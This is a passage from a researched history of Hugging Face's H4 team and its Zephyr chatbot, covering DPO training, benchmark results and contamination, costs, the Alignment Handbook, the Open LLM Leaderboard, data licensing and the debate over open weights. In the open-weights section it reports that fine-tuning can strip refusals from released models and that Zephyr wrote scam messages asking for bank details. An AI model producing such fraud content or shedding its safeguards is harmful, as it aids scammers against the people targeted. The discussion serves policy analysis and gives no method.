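H4 still had to find training settings that worked. In Super Data Science Podcast's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (RLHF), with Dr. Nathan Lambert* (2024), Lambert recalled that Zephyr needed a strangely low learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the model. The rate was one six-hundredth of the value people in the field jokingly recommend for everything. After one pass through the preference data, the model already ordered every training pair correctly, which usually means it is memorizing. But its test scores kept improving, and the final version was trained for three passes.

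### Did Zephyr beat ChatGPT?

Rajani told her Stanford audience that Zephyr "actually beats" ChatGPT. On one of the paper's two chat tests it did, narrowly:

| Model | MT-Bench (1–10) | AlpacaEval (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B | 7.34 | 90.60% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 6.86 | 92.66% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo (ChatGPT) | 7.94 | 89.37% |
| Claude 2 | 8.06 | 91.36% |
| GPT-4 | 8.99 | 95.28% |

AlpacaEval compares Zephyr with ChatGPT indirectly. GPT-4 compares each model's answers to 805 questions with those of an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, and a model's score is how often it wins. Zephyr scored 1.23 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5-turbo. Each score has a reported error of about one point, so the uncertainty in the difference is about 1.5 points, and the two were effectively tied. On MT-Bench, ChatGPT was clearly ahead.

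GPT-4 judged both tests, and it had also chosen the answers that Zephyr learned to imitate. Tunstall and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-4 favors models distilled from it, as well as long answers that may be wrong. The doping that Rajani had warned about could easily have added more than 1.23 points to Zephyr's score.

Zephyr scored 57.44 on TruthfulQA, the best result among the 7-billion-parameter models in the paper. But it may have been trained on the test questions, because Cui and colleagues had included them in UltraFeedback.

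The paper's experiments on separate training steps are more informative than its comparisons with rivals, because every version started from Mistral 7B:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.76% |
| SFT only | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then more SFT on the top-rated answers | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT, then one pass of DPO | 7.00 | 86.07% |
| SFT, then three passes of DPO (final Zephyr) | 7.34 | 90.60% |

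DPO alone failed partly because the model never learned the format of a conversation. It would answer a question and then repeatedly print the markers that separate speakers. Most of the model's ability came from SFT. Further SFT on the best answers from UltraFeedback lowered both scores, which suggests that the model benefited from the contrast with worse answers, not just from seeing good ones.

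Tunstall and colleagues reported that DPO greatly increased scores on both tests. After a single pass, the AlpacaEval gain was only 0.42 points, well within the error, and Rajani's description of the result as "only slightly better" than SFT was more accurate. Three passes gained about five points over SFT alone, which is harder to attribute to chance.

The researchers say they picked one of the paper's sample conversations to show Zephyr's skill with mathematical instructions. In it, a startup spends $8,000 on software in its first year and half as much in its second. The SFT model gave the two-year total as $16,000, while Zephyr correctly gave $12,000. Asked about a third year at half the previous amount, Zephyr correctly worked out $2,000 for that year but gave the three-year total as $12,000 instead of $14,000.

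### Did it cost less than $50?

When someone at Stanford asked what Zephyr had cost, Rajani said it took four hours on 16 of Nvidia's A100 chips, "so that's less than $50, I guess". That is 64 chip-hours, which would cost $50 or less only if each chip cost no more than 78 cents an hour. At $2 an hour, the run would cost $128. Tunstall had estimated more generally that fully fine-tuning models of this size on a single machine with several A100s cost hundreds to thousands of dollars.

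Rajani's guess is a reasonable rough price for repeating the final run, but it leaves out Mistral's work on the base model, H4's salaries and all the earlier runs. It also leaves out the cost of making the data, which H4 got for free. UltraFeedback alone required GPT-4 to score and criticize more than 250,000 answers. Rajani said she hadn't looked into what either dataset cost.

The half-million dollars paid for data, while the other figure covers computing, so comparing the two is misleading. The results do show that another group could now train a competitive small chatbot without buying human data, which H4 had not thought possible in January. They don't show that AI-written data was better than the data H4 had bought, because the purchased demonstrations trained Llama 2, while Zephyr started from Mistral. A fair test would have used the same base model for both.

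### After Zephyr

DPO was not widely used in the months before Zephyr. Lambert said that Christopher Manning, one of its inventors, later thanked him and his colleagues for making it "seem real". Some people doubted that DPO would work on larger models, but about a month after Zephyr, the Allen Institute for AI, Lambert's next employer, used H4's method and the same low learning rate on a model with 70 billion parameters. In mid-2024, Lambert still considered UltraFeedback the best open preference data and took this as a sign that people needed to make more.

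Zephyr's scores are now mainly of historical interest, and later work has changed the training method. According to the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, preference data works better when the answers come from the model being trained, or a closely related one, than when they come from a pool of popular models. UltraFeedback used such a pool. H4's abandoned plan to have raters compare the current model's answers every week was closer to this advice.

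By 2026, open developers could also train models without preference data when answers could be checked. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model earns a reward for a correct mathematical result or a program that passes its tests. RLHF Book's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* reserves preferences for questions with no right answer, such as which of two poems is better. Many of the factual questions that H4 had favored for its preference data would no longer need a rater.

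## Why the team shared its methods, and what it could not share

Tunstall's reasons for openness were practical. He told Humans of AI that new technology is "typically better done in a transparent way", so the team published code and data in the hope that other people would improve on them. He also mentioned drawbacks of closed models. A company may not want to send private data to somebody else's chatbot, and it can't stop the owner from changing the model.

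Lambert cared more about who understands AI and who controls it. Writing in Interconnects about his time at Hugging Face, he said the "trust us" approach of many top laboratories "has little grounding in real security strategy". He particularly wanted more transparency about reward models. He also said openness brings in "unexpectedly useful people". On the Super Data Science Podcast in 2024, he also worried about corporate capture. He said that if AI becomes as powerful as some people expect, it could produce companies ten times the size of Apple or Microsoft, and he didn't think anyone knew how the economy would work then.

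H4's releases could serve some of these aims better than others. Outsiders can use a public copy of ChatGPT's method to learn how such training works and where it goes wrong, and they can build on it, but they can't use it to find out how OpenAI actually trained ChatGPT.

### What the Alignment Handbook let people repeat

On November 10, 2023, the team published Zephyr's training code in the Alignment Handbook, a public code repository. According to its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *alignment-handbook*, few public resources explained how to train models on preferences, what data to collect and what to measure. Each recipe includes a file with all the settings for one training run, which a script reads to carry out the run. The instructions specify an exact version of PyTorch because a different one might change the result.

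Tunstall and colleagues posted their filtered versions of UltraChat and UltraFeedback, so nobody had to guess which conversations they had removed. They also posted checkpoints, or saved copies of a model. Hugging Face's *H4 Alignment Handbook* lists five, four of them for Zephyr's recipe. Of those four, two come from the SFT stage and two from DPO, and each pair includes a version made with QLoRA, a memory-saving method. Someone who wanted to test a rival to DPO could skip the first stage by starting from an SFT checkpoint. H4 itself released a comparison of DPO with two rivals in January 2024.

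A reader with enough computing power could therefore rerun both stages of Zephyr's training. But MT-Bench and AlpacaEval, the benchmarks used to grade the result, relied on GPT-4, which OpenAI could change or withdraw. Recreating the data also required OpenAI's models. Mistral had released its base model without the training data, so a reader could not repeat the pretraining either, which used the most computing power.

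The handbook also fell short of its plan. In the early version on PyPI's *The Alignment Handbook* page, the team promised to cover reward modeling and rejection sampling, in which a model writes several answers and keeps the best. By July 2025 the scripts covered neither. They handled SFT, DPO, further training of base models, and ORPO, a method that combines SFT with preference training. The team had also promised guides with its lessons from gathering human preferences, but the documentation still listed them as in progress. These guides would have been especially useful because few outsiders could afford to gather such data themselves. Lambert's RLHF Book eventually covered much of this material.

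Tunstall hoped that a community would improve the work. By about 2025, 29 people had contributed changes to the handbook, but he had made 50 of the 103 changes himself. Many more people used the handbook than worked on it. More than 5,000 had bookmarked the project, and people had made 454 copies to adapt.

### The Open LLM Leaderboard

Sharing a method is of limited use if nobody can tell whether it works better than another. According to Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* (2024), the RLHF team found it nearly impossible to compare published models. Developers reported scores without the code to reproduce them, and often chose prompts that gave their own model the best chance. On Beeching's leaderboard, which opened in 2023, every model answered the same questions in the same order. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*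 describes it as a wrapper around a free testing library from EleutherAI, a non-profit research lab. The leaderboard ran on spare time on Hugging Face's computing cluster.

When Zephyr came out, the leaderboard used four multiple-choice tests:

- ARC, on school science
- HellaSwag, on how an everyday scene would plausibly continue
- MMLU, on academic and professional subjects
- TruthfulQA, on common falsehoods

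Tunstall and colleagues used these tests mainly to check that fine-tuning hadn't damaged the base model's existing abilities. None of the tests measured how well a model converses or whether it would refuse a dangerous request.

More than two million people visited the leaderboard in ten months, and companies wrote to ask how to get their new models listed. That popularity gave developers a reason to aim for high scores. By mid-2024 models had reached the human baseline on ARC, HellaSwag and MMLU, and some had trained on material from TruthfulQA or from GSM8K, a math test added later. The GSM8K test also mistakenly treated a colon as the end of an answer, so some wordy models that could do the math scored zero.

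In June 2024 Hugging Face switched to six harder tests, including doctoral-level science questions, murder mysteries about a thousand words long, and instructions to use a particular word or format. It also corrected for guessing:

adjusted score = 100 × (raw score − chance score) / (100 − chance score)

A result below chance counts as zero. In Hugging Face's example, model A scores 0 on a test with written answers and 52 on a test with two choices per question, where guessing earns 50. Model B scores 10 and 40. A's raw average is 26 and B's is 25. After the correction, A's scores are 0 and 4 and B's are 10 and 0, so B leads with an average of 5 to A's 2.

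The new version lasted less than a year. In March 2025 burtenshaw wrote on the Hub that the leaderboard was "completed, retired, dead" and recommended a range of specialized leaderboards, so that people would no longer rely on a single company to evaluate every model. One developer replied angrily that people who trained their own models now had nowhere to compare them with models from the big providers. Hugging Face's *OpenEvals* page lists the project as archived, after it had evaluated more than 11,000 models.

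The leaderboard came closer than the handbook to the outside scrutiny Lambert wanted, because it tested developers' claims independently. But it tested only open models, so it did not include the laboratories that asked for trust.

### What contracts and licenses held back

H4 had meant to publish data from several of its contracts. Lambert wrote that legal discussions and "corporate loopholes" slowed some releases and stopped others. The vendors had some commercial reason to be reluctant, since a free dataset might reduce their future sales. RLHF Book warns that standard data contracts often forbid open release in their fine print. Lambert thought collecting data in-house would probably have helped, but the team was unlikely to have the time or money. Meta had the same trouble on a larger scale. According to Lambert, the Llama 2 team "definitely wanted" to share its training data, but the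 lawyers refused.

The demonstrations came out on the same day as the handbook. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for No Robots* describes 10,000 requests and answers written by people, with 500 of them set aside for testing. The number and mix of tasks match the team's purchase from Surge. The license forbids commercial use, and users soon asked why. In the Hugging Face discussion *non-commercial license*, someone replying for the team explained that the vendor had made this a condition of publishing the data. The vendor had also asked to remain anonymous, although Rajani had told her Stanford class about the purchase from Surge ten days before the release.

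One user found numerous errors in the dataset and came to report them, but decided to "throw it all away instead" after seeing the license. This is only one complaint, but the user had come to offer the kind of help Tunstall hoped openness would attract.

The team appears never to have published the preference dialogues, its larger purchase, though a small pilot set of ratings is on the Hub. Others have also had difficulty releasing such data. RLHF Book says that as of 2026 no open model had come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases of human preference data came from Nvidia, including *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), whose license permits commercial use.

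The AI-written data behind Zephyr required no vendor contract, but OpenAI's terms forbid customers to use its models' output to develop competing models. It is unclear how far those terms bind someone who only downloads a dataset and never agreed to them. *HelpSteer3-Preference* rates UltraFeedback only "moderate" for commercial use, while giving Anthropic's and Open Assistant's human-made datasets its top mark. By turning to distillation, H4 avoided a data vendor's explicit restriction but took on an uncertain one from OpenAI, whose work it was trying to reproduce.

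### The people who wrote the data

H4 paid extra for raters in the United States. Lambert called this "damage control", because the team knew it would not have full information about the raters' pay and working conditions. Rajani had said the team was following OpenAI's and Anthropic's example. Asking for raters in a particular country is a weak safeguard, because the team could learn little from a rater's location about what that person earned or how hard the vendor pushed them.

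The team got its raters through a vendor. It told the vendor which tasks it wanted and that no language model should write the answers. Lambert admitted that working conditions "did not lead the conversation", because the need for an open version of ChatGPT seemed so great. The team wanted RLHF to be more transparent, but on the No Robots dataset card, the section headed "Who are the annotators?" contains only a placeholder. Rajani's lecture gave the raters' age range and some of their qualifications, so the team could have filled in at least part of that section.

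### Weights that nobody can recall

The most serious objection to open release concerns a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A company that runs a closed model can block a user or fix a fault for everyone. Once people have downloaded the weights, however, deleting the original doesn't remove their copies. Safety training doesn't solve the problem, because fine-tuning can train a model to stop refusing requests much as it trained the model to refuse them. When OpenAI released open-weight models in August 2025, it warned that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get around refusals and that it couldn't revoke access. By then people were openly sharing versions of popular models with the refusals removed.

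The scripts in H4's handbook will train a model on whatever data the user supplies, whether polite refusals or instructions for fraud. Zephyr itself had little safety training to remove. When Tunstall and colleagues asked it for a scam text message, the SFT version wrote one about a $50,000 sweepstakes. The final version offered a free iPhone in exchange for bank details. It added that the message was fake and intended for education, but a scammer could simply delete that disclaimer.

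Lambert replies that keeping models closed has dangers too. In Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*, he argues that a variety of open models reduces the concentration of power and the "myopia in studying frontier safety". If only a few companies can examine strong models, their staff decide which dangers get attention. Open recipes also let researchers change one step of training and see what happens, but to do this they need the weights and data as well as a description.

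For example, in February 2024 the team added a recipe to the handbook for constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticize and rewrite its own answers according to written principles. This gave other people a way to add some of the safety training that Zephyr lacked.

For Zephyr, the reply is fairly convincing. Mistral had already released the base model, so withholding H4's version would have done little to hinder anyone who wanted to misuse it. The argument weakens as models grow more capable. If a model could give serious help with an attack, releasing its weights, which can't be undone, might do more harm than years of outside research could make up for. Developers can publish code, data and tests without the weights, but researchers who can't afford to train the model themselves would then lose much of the benefit. H4 never had to make that choice, because its models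 were far less capable than frontier models.

### The members and the name in 2026

Lambert writes in his farewell post that after his introduction to RLHF went viral, Hugging Face decided he should form a team, H4, around its success. In the summer of 2023 he gave a tutorial on RLHF at a conference in Hawaii, met a researcher from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and learned that it was hiring. He started there in October.

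One of Lambert's main projects at Ai2, Tülu 3, resembled H4's original plan. Meta had released the Llama 3 base model and an assistant it had trained from that model. In 2024 Lambert's group applied its own open recipe to the same base model, trying to beat Meta's assistant. He also worked on Olmo, a family of models that Ai2 publishes with their training data and code.

He left Ai2 by early June 2026 without announcing a new employer, but intended to keep working on open models. He wrote that fully open recipes for turning base models into assistants were "about as far behind as they ever have been" and that the gap was growing. He hoped to fix this but wasn't sure he would manage it that year.

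Rajani later founded Collinear AI, a start-up that helps companies test and improve their models. Tunstall seems to have stayed at Hugging Face. His Hugging Face profile, *Lewis Tunstall*, lists the company and H4 among his organizations but doesn't state a job. The Hub lists Beeching as a member of the handbook's page, but the models there date from January 2024 and don't show what he does now.

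H4's page on Hugging Face still carried the "helpful, honest, harmless, and huggy" motto in August 2026. The latest activity there was Tunstall's update to a reading list for the company's journal club and a colleague's new paper. In early 2025, the company's science page credited Zephyr, No Robots and the handbook to Hugging Face's science team as a whole and did not mention H4. Since the company organized research in small, informal groups, the team may never have had a definite closing date. But by 2026 H4 was mainly a name on the Hub, and its former members and colleagues were doing similar work under other names.

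The handbook's last listed recipe, from July 2025, is for SmolLM3, a small reasoning model that Hugging Face trained itself. Open-R1, which the company launched in January 2025, was closer to H4's first project. The Chinese company DeepSeek had released the weights of R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, but not the training data or code. Hugging Face set out to rebuild them in public. It planned to start with distillation, using R1's worked solutions as training data, and leave reinforcement learning for later. Unlike OpenAI, DeepSeek explicitly allowed people to train other models on R1's output.
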